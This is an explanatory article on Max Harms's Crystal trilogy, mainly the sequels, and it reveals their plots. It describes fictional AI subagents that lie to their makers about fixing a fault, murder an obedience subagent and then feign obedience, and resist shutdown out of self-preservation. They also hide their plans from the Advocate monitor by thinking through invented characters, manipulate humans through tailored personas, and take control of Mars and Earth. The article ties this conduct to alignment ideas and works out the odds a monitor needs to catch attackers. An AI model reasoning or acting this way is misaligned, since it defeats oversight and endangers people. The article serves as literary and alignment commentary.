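# Crystal Mentality and Crystal Eternity: the sequels to Max Harms's Crystal Society

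## The trilogy, its author and the minds inside Crystal

The Crystal trilogy is a series of science fiction novels, *Crystal Society*, *Crystal Mentality* and *Crystal Eternity*, by Max Harms, an AI researcher and writer who lives in the western United States. Several minds live inside its central figure, Crystal Socrates, an android that humans take for a single mind. Each mind has its own goal, and they have to bargain over what their one body does. They mostly cooperate in the first book but turn on one another in the sequels, and the Earth is eventually lost. What follows reveals the endings of both sequels.

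Since 2017 Harms has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals its makers would still approve of once it is more capable than they are. The author's note in *Sociedad, Trilogía Cristal Libro Uno* (2021), the Spanish edition of his first novel, connects his life and work to the rationality community, a movement that grew up around the website LessWrong and whose members worry a lot about minds smarter than ours. His later novel *Red Heart* has a separate setting. *A review of Red Heart, the new alignment novel by Max Harms* describes it as a spy story set inside a Chinese project to build general AI.

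The first novel, Harms's *Crystal Society*, was almost certainly published in 2016, although the book site Goodreads lists it as 2017. A reader reviewed it there in January 2016, and the Spanish edition carries a 2016 copyright. Goodreads gives 17 January 2017 for Harms's *Crystal Mentality* (2017), and readers' reviews from that February support this. *Crystal Eternity* was out by October 2018, when a Goodreads reader wrote of having finished the trilogy.

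Harms has said that he published the series with very little effort, gave the first book away and made no paperbacks until recently. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the entry above shurain's *Review of 'Crystal Society'*, which lists a paperback from March 2016. The first book has a Creative Commons licence, and Harms has promised to release it into the public domain on 1 January 2039, the year the story is set.

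### Rome, 2039

In the world of *Crystal Society*, automation has put hundreds of millions of people out of work, and an alien ship has arrived in orbit after a fourteen-year flight. The aliens have no mouths and no ordinary language, and their computers broadcast warnings that humans are perverts. They do not use names, so humans call them the nameless.

At Sapienza University in Rome, scientists have built an android around a crystal computer half a metre long. They made the limbs, sensors and software, but nobody on the project can explain the crystal, which takes seconds to solve problems that take other supercomputers days. The crystal is nameless technology, though the characters only suspect this at first.

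Sadiq Naresh, who leads the work on the android's motivation, expected its separate "goal threads" to fuse into one self because they had to share one body, but they never did. Harms opens the story on the day the scientists nearly find out. The android asks Naresh whether he is going to kill "one of us", and Mira Gallo, who supervises the project's ethics, wants to shut the system down. The minds inside hurriedly create a new one, Face, to deal with humans. They then falsely tell the scientists that they have repaired the fault, and from then on the android calls itself "I". Face, who narrates most of the story, is astonished at how easily the lie works.

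Captain Zephyr and Myrodyn become important later. Zephyr commands the American soldiers who guard the laboratory, and Face courts her online by posing as a young woman called Crystal Mathews. Myrodyn, a brilliant and abrasive AI researcher who cannot bear to be touched, takes over Gallo's job and is the first person to learn that the android is many minds.

### Seven minds and what they want

The books call these minds siblings; subagents is the plainer word. Halfway through the first novel there are seven.

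| Subagent | What it wants | How this shows in *Crystal Society* |
|---|---|---|
| Face | To know humans, and to have every one of them know and adore her. She calls this The Purpose. | She lies whenever a lie protects her reputation. |
| Growth | To be stronger in every way: skill, standing, money, equipment | He teaches himself programming weeks before the others see any use for it. |
| Safety | To survive | He vows to oppose any escape plan with more than a 3 per cent risk of death. |
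| Wiki | To know everything that was ever the case | He objects to lies on principle, but Face thinks he would kill a child to learn something trivial. |
| Dream | To be clever and find the loophole nobody else has seen | He shuts Wiki away for an hour after losing an argument to him. |
| Vista | To perceive the whole universe in every detail and from every angle | She misses fourteen minutes of Naresh's talk, partly because she is studying the fit of his trousers. |
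| Heart | To give humans satisfaction, guided by a built-in sense of morality | She works out how she would support bakers if her own baking cost them their jobs. |

Vision, who becomes one of Face's strongest rivals, is not yet among them.

Each entry in the middle column is a terminal goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. Face works out the difference within moments of waking. She doesn't mind death in itself, but if she died she could not know anyone or be adored by anyone, so she wants to stay alive. Every other subagent reasons from its own goal to the same conclusion. An earlier generation of siblings noticed that they all needed to survive, so they built Safety, a mind whose only terminal goal is survival.

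The scientists miss this. Naresh has run tests and is satisfied that the android has no drive to preserve itself. When Gallo presses the point, Dream has the android answer that self-preservation is a goal but that no thread is devoted to it. The second claim is a lie, because Safety is devoted to self-preservation and is still alive. It would have misled her even if true, because the other subagents would still have fought to live.

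Harms builds two ideas from alignment theory into this cast, both named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal. Harms's subagents all reason clearly, and they get better at it as the story goes on, but none of them reasons its way out of what it wants. Learning more never makes Wiki care about children, for example. Harms can't prove the thesis in a novel, since he chose the goals and decided that they would hold, but he can show from the inside how a very clever mind might find nothing odd about wanting only one thing.

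The second idea, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals require many of the same means. Face and Growth are the best example. Face wants attention and Growth wants power, but somebody who saw only their actions would have a hard time telling which was which. When the siblings find a way around the university's internet restrictions, Growth wants servers and bank accounts because his purpose is to have more, while Face wants to get onto social networks and dating sites. Both plans require money, encryption and keeping the scientists from suspecting anything. Both siblings also have a use for human goodwill. When Face wants the android to make a disparaging remark about Myrodyn to the scientists he has just annoyed, Growth holds her back until she explains what it will gain them. Afterwards he rewards her, because he regards goodwill as capital, like money.

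Gallo tells her colleagues that intelligent minds weigh their values against each other, so no list of laws will control them, and a machine that wants to survive can justify stealing, fleeing or ignoring orders. She warns that a mistake could end organic life on Earth. Face finds the argument absurd, since she sees no reason to kill the people whose love she wants. She also thinks that humans would kill in some circumstances, yet nobody proposes to switch them off. Her complaint about double standards is fair, but her defence covers only her own goal. She doesn't consider what Growth might do with a planet, which the third novel shows through Acorn, an offshoot of Growth.

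### Sharing one body

The siblings settle disputes with a currency they call strength. A subagent must spend strength to move the body or speak through it, and the more the others oppose it, the more it must spend. That strength goes to the siblings it overrode, so they have more to spend in later disputes. A subagent also automatically receives strength, as gratitude, when it does something that serves another's goal. Vista, for example, earns strength from the newborn Face by pointing out where the humans' faces are. Siblings can also lend strength or trade it for information. When only one of them can use something at a time, such as their first secret email account, they auction it and split the payment among the rest.

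Each of Crystal's subagents puts whatever it expects the others to value into a shared memory, but also has private thoughts that the others can't read. A subagent can split itself to do several jobs at once, though each part is less intelligent than the whole.

This works well for a long time, and Growth has a theory of why. In a speech to the scientists, the android uses an argument that Growth took from the economist David Ricardo. Even if one party is better at everything, both gain when each specialises in the work that requires it to give up the least other work, and trades for the rest. Face wonders whether the same logic explains her siblings. Vista sees better than Wiki, Wiki theorises better than Vista, and each may do better by trading with the other than by working alone with twice the brainpower.

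But the siblings learn that trade beats conquest only while nobody is strong enough to take what the others have. Early on, Dream earns a huge store of strength by talking Gallo out of the shutdown, and one of the first things he does with it is force Wiki into stasis. Stasis cuts a subagent off from the body, the internet and the other minds without erasing it. The prisoner can do little besides think and defend itself. Face later spends more than four hours in stasis, occupied with the philosophy of Hume and Locke.

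### Sacrifice, Advocate and Heart

The minds can also kill one another, which is much easier than creating a new one. The scientists' original design included a subagent called Sacrifice, whose goal was to obey humans. She fought every action that humans had not approved, spending her strength as fast as she gained it, and her siblings murdered her. The scientists noticed that the android had stopped following orders, wiped every mind in it and started again. The second generation planned in private so that she wouldn't suspect anything, killed her too, and then acted obedient. They also created Safety, and his caution gave them away. After another wipe, the third generation killed Sacrifice as soon as it could and has pretended to be obedient ever since.

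The scientists' remedy was Advocate, a simple process that acts against any subagent that means to kill another and presses the siblings to wake anyone they have put into stasis. Its strength never runs out. But the first version could not plan ahead, so it fought for Sacrifice during her murder and lost interest once she was dead.

When Myrodyn discovers all this, the android threatens him with violence. He agrees to keep the siblings' plurality secret, and in return they agree to help design a better Advocate and accept a replacement for Sacrifice.

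The first book's best argument is about what the replacement should want. Naresh wants it to be obedient. He says humans should decide what is right, and that a machine built centuries ago with its makers' morals fixed in place would have approved of slavery. Myrodyn answers that nobody can be both completely moral and completely obedient, because sometimes it is right to refuse. He would make the android want to match human values, whatever those turn out to be, and let it ask a person it trusts to change its goals when it finds flaws in them. Much of Harms's later research is about the same disagreement under the name of corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down.

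Myrodyn gets most of what he wants in Heart. She is kind to humans but a tyrant to her siblings, because her goal gives her no reason to care about minds that aren't human. Myrodyn and his colleagues have given her unlimited strength, so she can always outbid the others for control of the body. Wiki uses Ricardo's argument to try to persuade her that the society is a partnership and that holding the others hostage will hurt her own goal. Heart considers this and decides to keep them as servants.

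The new Advocate is a safeguard against murder, but it ends up protecting Heart's dictatorship. It can see through the walls around private thoughts, and when Safety thinks of destroying Heart, it strips him of his strength and leaves him helpless for minutes. The others have to train themselves to think only of justice and equality, a trick Face learned from a book about doublethink. Advocate does not count endless stasis as death, so Heart can threaten to shut a sibling away permanently, and Face's appeals fail.

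The siblings still have their hidden internet connection, which Heart doesn't know about. They earn money by editing manuscripts and doing odd jobs, and plan to hire mercenaries to seize the android and make its minds equal again. Heart has to go willingly, so they need her to believe that humans want her to escape, and Dream starts trying to win her trust. Meanwhile Avram Malka, a cyborg they hired, infiltrates the Red Eagles, a terrorist movement that organises riots over unemployment, and reports that the Eagles plan to destroy the android.

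Thieves eventually steal the android from the project, and Crystal leaves Earth. At the start of *Crystal Mentality*, Face has hijacked a nameless ship and is heading for Mars. Heart no longer rules by then, since the siblings are again fighting for control of the body, which they could not do against a mind with endless strength. Myrodyn later builds Athena, the AI that guards human survivors in the third book, as a descendant of Heart.

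The battle for the body is unsurprising given how Growth behaves. During the plot against Heart, Wiki agrees to give Heart a bad answer and take the punishment, so that Dream will look trustworthy by comparison. Face can't believe that Wiki would do this for the common good, and asks Growth what he offered him. Growth admits that he promised Wiki a sum of strength, due exactly one week after Heart falls. Face is glad he told her, and says that having a common enemy will not stop the rest of them from struggling for power.

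## Crystal Mentality: the subagents go to war

The second novel, *Crystal Mentality*, opens aboard the hijacked alien ship (Harms, 2021, in the Spanish edition, *Mentalidad, Trilogía Cristal Libro Dos*). Crystal is travelling with six humans, all Red Eagles, led by Captain Zephyr, who also led the cell that stole the android from Rome. The ship's gravity is nearly three times Earth's and the heat is dangerous. One of the six, an American deserter called Nathan Daniels, already wishes he had stayed behind and gone to prison.

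### The nameless

People on Earth assumed the nameless were the large four-legged animals that came to meetings. Crystal tells the party that these animals, the walkers, are only messengers. The minds in charge are black, broad-leaved vines called stalks, which cover the ground where the humans have pitched camp. The stalks use computers to steer robots and talk by radio, but they hate talking. They have no innate capacity for language, and Crystal compares their position to having to factorise a quadratic equation before saying hello. Zephyr would like to thank the stalks for the lift, but Crystal doubts that gratitude would mean anything to them.

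Tavonda Davis, a doctor on Mars, looks after the only one of three young walkers to survive the journey. The walker works out that a white button brightens its room, but a couple of hours later it has forgotten. Stalks, the other kind of body, can remember far more than a human, and stalks and walkers exchange knowledge as fluids through the walker's lower mouth.

This species builds starships but has no use for friendship, thanks or conversation, and Zephyr keeps expecting it to be polite. Face makes much the same mistake about her siblings for half the book, because she thinks of them as members of a household.

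Nearly everything the humans know about the nameless comes from Crystal, which has a reason to control what they hear. The nameless never agreed to carry anyone to Mars. A lie Dream told keeps them obedient, and Crystal has to confess to the coercion after one of the nameless's robots speaks to Daniels in English. Crystal forbids the humans to talk to the nameless, and mentions that it could easily reach Mars alone and blame the humans' deaths on a torn tent.

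Safety wants to kill the humans and suggests piercing the tents while they sleep. Face and Growth talk him out of it on practical grounds. Growth expects the siblings to dominate Mars within 128 days of arriving if they can start from the Eagles' colony, and Face points out that the colonists will know who was supposed to be on board. They hide the conversation from Heart, who would object to murder on principle.

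Zephyr, by now Crystal's lover, demands to know why it is friendly one moment, threatening the next and then apologetic. Crystal's tone keeps changing because Safety, Face, Heart and Dream keep taking control of its voice from one another. Zephyr rightly concludes that Crystal is a liar, but doesn't guess that several subagents are speaking through it.

### Sixty-one per cent a person

The Eagles' colony on Mars, Rodríguez Station, bans robots, although its mines secretly run on them. In the blurb to the English edition, Harms describes the Martians as people who left to escape Earth's "high-tech decadence". The colony's leader, Pedro Velasco, puts Crystal before a tribunal to decide whether it is a person. Part of the evidence is a film, supposedly of Crystal's memories, faked by Mask, a copy of Face that the siblings created for the job. Growth insisted on building a wish to die into Mask,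 so that she would delete herself afterwards. The colonists vote 61 per cent to 39 that Crystal is a person with rights.

Over the following weeks Crystal adopts a different persona for each person it needs. It presents itself to fourteen-year-old Sheyla Azevedo as a lonely seven-month-old child who can't spell. Sheyla distracts a guard one night so they can look at the flowers in the station's church. Crystal then insists on making its own flower, and Sheyla reluctantly goes along to the factory, where she falls asleep. She wakes at half past five to find a beautiful metal flower, two robot arms and a scout robot. Tavonda Davis knows Crystal as Crys, a handsome man who shares her hobbies. When she remarks that in a story an AI this flattering would be after something, he acts so wounded that she tries to take it back. Velasco gets a female robot. He believes that it is Crystal and that he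 has stolen it from Zephyr, and he drops the ban on AI.

Heart, the subagent with a conscience, does most of this work. Her goal is to satisfy humans, which doesn't require leaving them in charge. People end up happier, and her siblings reward her with strength. By mid-January, Crystal can watch all 187 people on the station and move more than five hundred robot arms. Heart also stops Safety when he proposes letting the air out.

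### Face finds out that she is not Crystal

Just after the vote, Crystal is lying in bed with Zephyr while Face reads the station's message board. Some of the siblings have been flooding the shared memory with nonsense, and Face wonders why Dream and Vista keep attacking Growth. Power helps anyone to see and to invent, so Growth's goal would suit them both if the siblings were all one mind. But Growth wants power for itself, and matter used for Vista's cameras can't also be used for statues of Face.

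An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes what happens when an agent replaces that model and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. For example, an agent might want to hold a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by its makers as the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, it can't tell whether it is succeeding.

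De Blanc proposed translating states of the new model into states of the old one. Let *U* be the function that scores states of the old model. The agent looks for a map φ from each new state to the old state it most resembles, or to several old states with probabilities attached. It then scores a new state *s* as *U*(φ(*s*)), taking the probability-weighted average if φ gives several old states. The best map is the one that lets either model replace the other when predicting what actions will do and what the agent will sense.

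de Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of a search program matched each end with the same end and divided the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner ones. The goal survived: the right-hand end still scores 1 and every other square scores 0.

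Face's case is harder because her new model splits what she cared about in two. In her old model, "me" meant both the mind that pursues The Purpose and the android that humans know, so anyone who admired Crystal was admiring her. She could have kept "me" attached to Crystal, and Zephyr's love would still have counted in full. Instead, she attaches it to her own mind. Crystal becomes a nickname for a group, and almost nobody in the universe has ever known Face. She wants to shout to Zephyr that she exists, but the others would stop her.

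Harms makes this feel like a discovery, and part of it is, because she had missed that her siblings want different things. But that fact doesn't tell her whose fame The Purpose was about. She chooses without noticing, and the choice turns a contented mind into one that has nearly all of its goal still to achieve. De Blanc's method might not have made the choice for her. De Blanc describes it as ad hoc, limited to a certain class of models and impractical for large ones. De Blanc did suggest that, before switching the machine on, programmers could have it translate its goal into every model it might adopt, but nobody in Rome did that.

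### Why nobody can trust an ally

Face now has to work out who else knows. By mid-January she judges it like this:

| Subagent | When it saw the conflict | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Probably first, on Earth | Moved a copy of himself into memory he can edit, and made it cleverer |
| Dream and Vista | On Earth | Rewrote themselves, joined forces and cut Growth off from the internet |
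| Face | After the vote | Started rebuilding herself in secret |
| Safety | Perhaps early | Builds robots when he should be improving his mind |
| Wiki and Heart | Not yet | Carry on as before |

In a passage from the English edition on Goodreads, Face despairs of Wiki, who "hadn't even made the basic conclusion that our goals were perpendicular". The word fits because the siblings need the same computers, metal and energy for unrelated things, and none wants the reverse of what another wants.

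A small lead matters because intelligence can improve the means of getting more intelligence. Face compares this growth to that of a family. If every couple has two daughters and two sons, fifteen generations produce about 32,000 people. If each generation of mothers has one more daughter than the last, the number runs into trillions. Whoever starts first takes over everything unless the others unite against them.

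Face considers an alliance with Safety but sees that he would change sides the moment Growth offered to spare him. Rewriting himself wouldn't reliably prevent this. If he gave betrayal an infinite penalty, avoiding it would become the only thing he cared about, and because every action carries some risk of betrayal, he might kill himself to be certain. With a finite penalty, a big enough bribe would still work. He might also hide a process that undoes the change, or learn something that alters what "betrayal" means to him, as Face has just done with "me". And Safety would resist the rewrite because it would make him somebody else. Face decides that only a merger would be secure. Dream and Vista have merged into Vision. Face thinks this killed Dream, who must have found it very clever to trick Vista into becoming a mind that could beat Growth and was neither of them.

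She also thinks that cooperation depends on being able to punish treachery later. In her view, everyone knows that the contest for the universe will have a last battle, after which nobody can punish cheating. They will therefore cheat in that battle, so also in the one before it, and so on back to the present. This argument is weaker than she believes, because it requires everyone to know which battle is the last. She later forms a pact with Growth without merging, and the pact holds for a while.

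Advocate is the process that is supposed to stop the siblings from killing one another. An example, not one of Harms's, shows how often it would have to catch attackers. Suppose that peace gives each of two minds 0.5 of what it wants, and a successful surprise attack gives the attacker 0.7. Advocate catches attackers with probability *d*, and those it catches get nothing. An attack then yields 0.7(1 − *d*) on average. Peace is better only when 0.5 is more than 0.7(1 − *d*), so *d* must be above 2/7, or about 0.29. If Advocate catches half of all attackers, an attack yields 0.35 on average and a sensible mind stays peaceful, but if it catches one in ten, an attack yields 0.63 and is the better choice.

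Face has already found a way to push *d* towards zero. To keep her mind on the war, she invents Greek characters and thinks through them. Basileus is a king who wants power, Sophist wants knowledge, and Hoplite is a soldier who guards The Purpose. Advocate reads Face's thoughts but mistakes Hoplite for her model of some human. This lets Hoplite plan to murder all of Face's siblings while she sincerely disapproves of him.

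The other numbers get worse too. If the winner can expect 0.9, because a small lead now means owning everything later, Advocate has to catch more than 44 per cent of attackers. Peace is also worth less than 0.5 to a mind that thinks the other may strike first. And Advocate, which is still dim, has to guard siblings who are getting smarter every week.

### How to rebuild a mind

Face can't edit her own code without using the android's body, which the others would notice. To get around this, she turns to Mask, who had deleted herself. A hidden log of the body's sensors recorded the whole deletion, including a complete description of Mask. Face uses it to reconstruct Mask in unprotected memory, replaces Mask's wish to die with The Purpose and switches her on.

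The copy wakes alone, confused about why it is alive. It can think about killing everyone and nothing happens, because Advocate can't reach it. Face then feeds it raw data instead of sights and sounds, all about how minds like hers work. The copy hates this and wants to watch Zephyr enjoying a song. It keeps trying to ignore the data until Face overwrites the part of it that can ignore things like that.

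The result is Face→Mirror, a mind that understands only artificial minds. It has seen The Purpose written out about 600,000 times and holds it sacred, yet it couldn't tell a human from an asteroid. Face knew a human as somebody whose smile it could read, but to Mirror "human" is an abstraction, even though it still exists to be adored by humans. It plans to kill the siblings, reorganise the Earth and take the universe. De Blanc assumed that the agent's senses stay the same while its model changes, but Face has changed both.

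The outer Face questions Mirror at length about whether it still serves The Purpose, and Mirror gives the answers that will convince her. Harms has Mirror answer in good faith, but a mind with a corrupted goal could have said the same things, and Face is less intelligent than Mirror and can no longer follow its thoughts. Face then hands over control, and her original mind becomes an empty shell that passes messages to whatever is running behind it.

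Mirror builds specialists. Face→Human keeps the old understanding of people, and others handle war, physics, economics and the nameless. Some are large and slow, for deep problems, and others are small and quick. Every successor must pass an intelligence test and an examination on The Purpose. But all the siblings still run on one crystal and act through one body, so none of them can destroy the rest. The first to copy itself onto a computer outside the crystal will win.

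### The battle at the wreck

The final chapters take place at a base around a wreck, at least a month's walk from the colony of Maṅgala-Mukhya. The siblings have rebuilt a nameless ion engine there and told the humans that it belongs to a weapons platform for defending Mars. They actually plan to fly to Earth in a craft light enough to outrun the nameless mothership.

Face now has two secrets. The first is that she intends to beat Growth, her partner, as well as Vision. The second is her plan for Zephyr, who was badly burned and has new artificial legs. Face has put a program in the legs that runs independently of the network. She has told Zephyr that a monster, a program from the nameless ship, has got into the machines and is fighting Crystal for control. Zephyr's job is to reach the bunker where the crystal lies and pull out its cables.

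Vision moves first by having a separate piece of crystal, Shard 5, loaded aboard the ship against the plan. Face guesses that Vision means to copy herself into it. Face sends robots to interfere, and Safety attacks her. Then Safety and both halves of Vision call out to Advocate, correctly, that Growth and Face are trying to kill them. Vision has been training Advocate for this moment by teaching it to follow a thought into private memory, and Advocate forces its way through the shell of Face's old mind.

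Face protests that Safety and Vision are the murderers, which is also true. Whoever has attention to spare for the argument wins it. When Vision turns to something else, Face and Growth persuade Advocate, the safeguard, to hunt their enemies. Advocate can't make sense of minds stored outside protected memory, but Safety is the only one who hasn't learned to hide, so Advocate sees his violent intentions and puts him in stasis.

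Outside, Zephyr is fighting her way through hundreds of machines. Safety has driven a truck at her, small robots are tearing at her suit, and Growth is taking over armed robots that will obey only him. Vision asks Face to turn on Growth, who will kill them both if he survives. Face agrees on condition that the attack on Zephyr stops. She tells Growth that she is tricking Vision, and tells the reader that this is partly true. Vision asks Face why one human matters when there are billions, and says the two of them could rule the galaxy.

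Face doesn't take the offer. She stops controlling the robots around Zephyr and puts all her effort into attacking the ship, so Vision has to release the robots too and repair the damage. With nobody controlling them, the robots lose interest. Face then announces that Zephyr is about to disconnect them all. Growth begs for a new alliance, gets no answer and joins Vision against Face. Within a few minutes, every pair among the three has allied or tried to, roughly as Face predicted when she decided that alliances couldn't last.

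Zephyr, short of air, drops through the hatch, tears out the cables and collapses.

By this point it is hard to say what Zephyr is to Face. The word "love" came mostly from Heart, who said it so often that Face worried it made Crystal look clingy. Zephyr gave up her place at the station to get Crystal its tribunal, and the person she loved in return doesn't exist. Face did count her as a friend and missed her during the weeks of hard thinking. In the battle Face turns down very good offers to protect Zephyr, but she also needs Zephyr alive to switch off Face's siblings, so protecting her and winning require the same actions. Afterwards Face believes Zephyr is dead, and her immediate regret is that nobody is left to carry the crystal back to Maṅgala-Mukhya and switch the siblings off.

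Growth killed the other four people at the base, Shao, Atília, Jarvis and Liam, during the fighting.

Face, Growth and Vision are now shut in together without sensors or limbs, and Vision won't stop laughing. Growth says he has won, because Acorn, the offshoot he left on Earth, is still running. Vision thinks he is probably right. She launched a program against Acorn before leaving Earth, but she doubts it worked and expects that Acorn already secretly controls the planet. She is delighted anyway, because a copy of her is in space aboard Shard 5, free of Advocate and everyone else. The copy will get the mothership to bomb the crystal, or bomb it itself, and then go after Acorn, which Vision calls a puzzle worthy of her genius.

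Zephyr is alive. She wakes beside the motionless robots with a patch over the tear in her suit and no memory of putting it there. She straps the silent crystal to her back, finds a rover and drives off into the night, telling the crystal that love wins in the end.

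## Crystal Eternity: the destruction of Earth and the fight over the survivors

*Eternidad* (Harms, 2021), the Spanish edition of the third novel, picks up the story five days after the battle that cut Face off from the world. Zephyr has carried the silent crystal to Maṅgala-Mukhya, the Indian station on Mars, and persuaded the technicians to restart it in a way that is supposed to clear out an alien virus. Face made up the virus, and the restart wakes her while leaving her siblings switched off, with even Advocate missing.

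Face first pretends to be the crystal's operating system. Then she writes a confession to the station's director, Tilak Patel. She tells him that Socrates was never one mind but had good parts and bad parts. She says she is the part that loves people and wants them to flourish, and that the bad parts have escaped and threaten the Earth. Most of this is accurate, except her flattering account of herself. She wants to make the staff curious and distracted rather than to look trustworthy, and while they argue about the confession, she tricks them into giving her control of the station.

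Face almost loses it again at once. She wakes Vision to question her, and within moments Vision is taking Face's mind apart. Face survives partly because Zephyr, armed with a broom, fights past several men to plug a cable back in. Face then thins the air until the men pass out. She makes sure they recover, because she wants them to adore her.

### How the Earth is lost

The trouble on Earth started ten weeks earlier. Harms tells much of it through Xandra, a nine-year-old whose parents had her genes altered to make her brilliant. Her father, Robert Stephano, owns the space line that took Crystal up to the nameless. The FBI is holding the family at home in Texas, along with Myrodyn. The agent in charge really works for WIRL, a network of cyborgs with linked minds. WIRL has been trying to start a war with the nameless because it thinks a common enemy will unite humanity.

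Myrodyn thinks the nameless hardly matter. He admits that the code he wrote to control the android failed, and that the android is now seeking power for its own ends. He had kept this even from Stephano because he feared spies. He says the world will be ash by the time Xandra reaches puberty.

Then a virus called Neurotoxin gets into WIRL's linked minds and starts making demands about an acorn. Vision launched Neurotoxin before she left Earth, and it is hunting Acorn, an AI nobody in the house has heard of. Xandra is sick of adults who treat everyone as an enemy, and asks whether anybody has tried inviting Acorn to be friends. They try it, and Acorn agrees to discuss getting rid of Neurotoxin. The idea is generous but terrible, since they are offering to help the most dangerous mind on the planet against the one program fighting it.

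Governments make the same mistake on a larger scale. The UAN, one side in a war in Africa, wins ground with robot tanks that nobody knew it had. In February 2040 the news breaks that Acorn designed the tanks, and politicians around the world hope Acorn will defend them against the nameless, who have killed colonists on Mars and are on their way back. Face finds signs that Acorn is also gaining access to the American nuclear arsenal. By the time Face is fighting Acorn in New York, using robots she controls from Mars, Acorn's soldiers come from human governments.

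The humans who might have resisted are busy fighting one another. Malka, the cyborg who once worked for the siblings, escapes from the house in Texas and goes off to torture and kill members of Divinity, a crime ring that controls people through addictive helmets. He thinks Divinity is the real threat and that Myrodyn is in love with a fantasy about evil AI. Face soon tries to recruit Divinity against Acorn.

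Acorn's machines spread over most of the Earth and kill most of its people. Perhaps hundreds of millions survive in remote places. Vision has a treaty with Acorn and holds human captives in the Nexus, a fortress in Tokyo.

### Ro and the coin

Vision finds humans unbearable and would like to be rid of them, but she keeps some alive because of Ro, a law that she and Face believe is built into reality. Under Ro, any attempt to completely wipe out humanity or the nameless will somehow fail. To prove it, Vision points a pistol at Xandra and tosses a coin with an eye on one side and an acorn on the other. If the acorn comes up, she swears, she will kill Xandra and every other human in her power. The eye comes up. Vision says she was doing her best to get the acorn, which would make the result stronger evidence than the same toss by anyone else.

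Ro protects kinds of being but does little for individuals, so the machines can satisfy it by keeping a few captives while they slaughter nearly everyone else. Acorn seems to have avoided even that requirement. Vision suspects that Acorn is growing new humans in its strongholds. Zephyr later works out the real answer, which has something to do with flesh as a refuge, but Harms never explains it.

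As a thought experiment about AI, this is the weakest part of the book. Vision has no reason of her own to spare anybody, and without Ro she would presumably have spared nobody. Harms seems to have done this deliberately, since he put a line promising no miracles before the story and the coin has "DEUS EX" engraved on it.

Vision had a better idea about coins when she told Xandra that tossing a weighted coin beats going to war. Suppose Vision has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would ruin half of the prize (these numbers are not Harms's). Fighting is then worth 0.3 of the prize to her and 0.2 to Acorn. A coin weighted 60 to 40 is worth 0.6 and 0.4, so both should prefer it. But whoever loses the toss has nothing and would then do better by fighting. Vision says that only a god can be trusted to honour the result, and that humans would keep resisting.

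Xandra answers that if she loses, Vision can rewrite her brain to make her Vision's friend and stop her fighting. Vision likes this and offers a bet. If the coin shows the eye or the acorn, Vision will do as she pleases with Xandra. If it shows Xandra's face, which isn't on the coin, Vision will give up the Nexus and everything else she has on Earth. Xandra has come to install Athena, the AI Myrodyn designed, and only wants a distraction. While the coin is in the air, she grabs the pistol and shoots Vision's body, which turns out to be a puppet. But the coin has landed on its edge, where a flaw in the metal looks a little like a face. Vision decides that Ro has spoken, switches Athena on and leaves.

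She keeps her word even though Xandra has just shot her. She is the most scrupulous machine in the trilogy about keeping bargains, but within hours she has destroyed most life on Earth.

### The Moon and the Sun

Acorn attacks Tokyo the moment Vision's defences drop. As Athena launches the Nexus into space with its survivors aboard, Xandra begs her to wait for her father, but Athena tells her that he has been dead for almost a day.

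Vision concludes from her exile that cooperation isn't possible. She has already used the nameless mothership to break up the Moon, and the ship still obeys her because the nameless are absorbed in a virtual world and haven't noticed. Now she drops the pieces on Earth, and the first pass destroys most of Acorn's installations. India melts, the sea covers the Netherlands, and after about five hours the air averages 451 degrees Fahrenheit. Vision, who is half Dream and half Vista, wants only to watch the universe and make jokes about it. A line from the English edition on Goodreads, "All I want is to hear my husband, the god of negative space", sounds like one half of her talking about the other.

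Hundreds of Acorn's warships get away, so Face offers Vision a trade. Vision takes over Face's factories on Mars and Face takes over the mothership, with the nameless still inside. Face has rigged the factories with explosives to kill Vision, but Vision expected this and disarms them. Then Face sends a message that makes Acorn's whole fleet chase her, including four ships that were closing in on Athena. Neither Vision nor the narrator of the last chapter ever finds out what the message was.

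After a chase of nearly three weeks, Face dives into the Sun. The nameless die with her, which Ro is supposed to forbid, and the Sun erupts. Vision thinks of the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. The eruption destroys Acorn's fleet, melts the surface of Mars and strips the Earth of its remaining air and water. Face has used an entire people as bait, and her goal gives her no reason to care because they weren't human.

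Several parties share the blame for Earth's destruction. Growth left Acorn behind, and Acorn did most of the killing. Myrodyn's secrecy wasted months in which someone might have listened, WIRL wanted a war, and governments armed a machine they didn't understand. Face took Maṅgala-Mukhya by fraud, so the people best placed to help her had good reason not to. Xandra's bet is the hardest to judge. It saved everyone aboard the Nexus but ended the arrangement under which Vision had left the Earth alone. Acorn was spreading so fast that the people in hiding would probably have died anyway.

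### What Face does with Zephyr

After taking the station, Face has Zephyr address its residents. Zephyr compares humanity to the sabre-toothed cats, which died out when people arrived with fire and spears, and says that Face is their only hope. It was Face's idea to present the arrangement as a human leader with an AI assistant. Nobody claps, and Zephyr then shuts herself in the server room to guard the crystal, since the residents might attack her outside.

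Face builds a simulated world for Zephyr. Zephyr's legs are artificial, but she can feel the grass under her feet because Face controls the nerves in them. She tears off the headset and shouts that Face is made of lies and that the simulation is another. Face pleads with her to put the headset back on, massages her feet, and they make love. Two weeks later, Zephyr leaves the simulation only to sleep and use the toilet.

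By then Face has given Zephyr a library in which she can relive any of Face's memories. Zephyr finds this openness so intimate that she feels unworthy of it. But Face runs the library, along with everything else Zephyr sees, so Zephyr cannot check whether a memory is complete or even real. Face had warned her that Heart might one day put everyone into a simulation for their own good.

Towards the end of the book, Zephyr's mind is running on Face's machines, between 200 and 500 times faster than a human brain, and a few weeks have felt like years. She says "I" to mean both Zephyr and Face. She feels that she was a child all her life and has finally grown up, and she loves what she has become. Her approval is weaker evidence that the change was good for her because Face made the mind that approves. Vision says that Face ate her humans. Before the dive into the Sun, Face sends Zephyr and the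 other Martians towards the asteroid belt as "angels", minds in robot bodies the size of a car.

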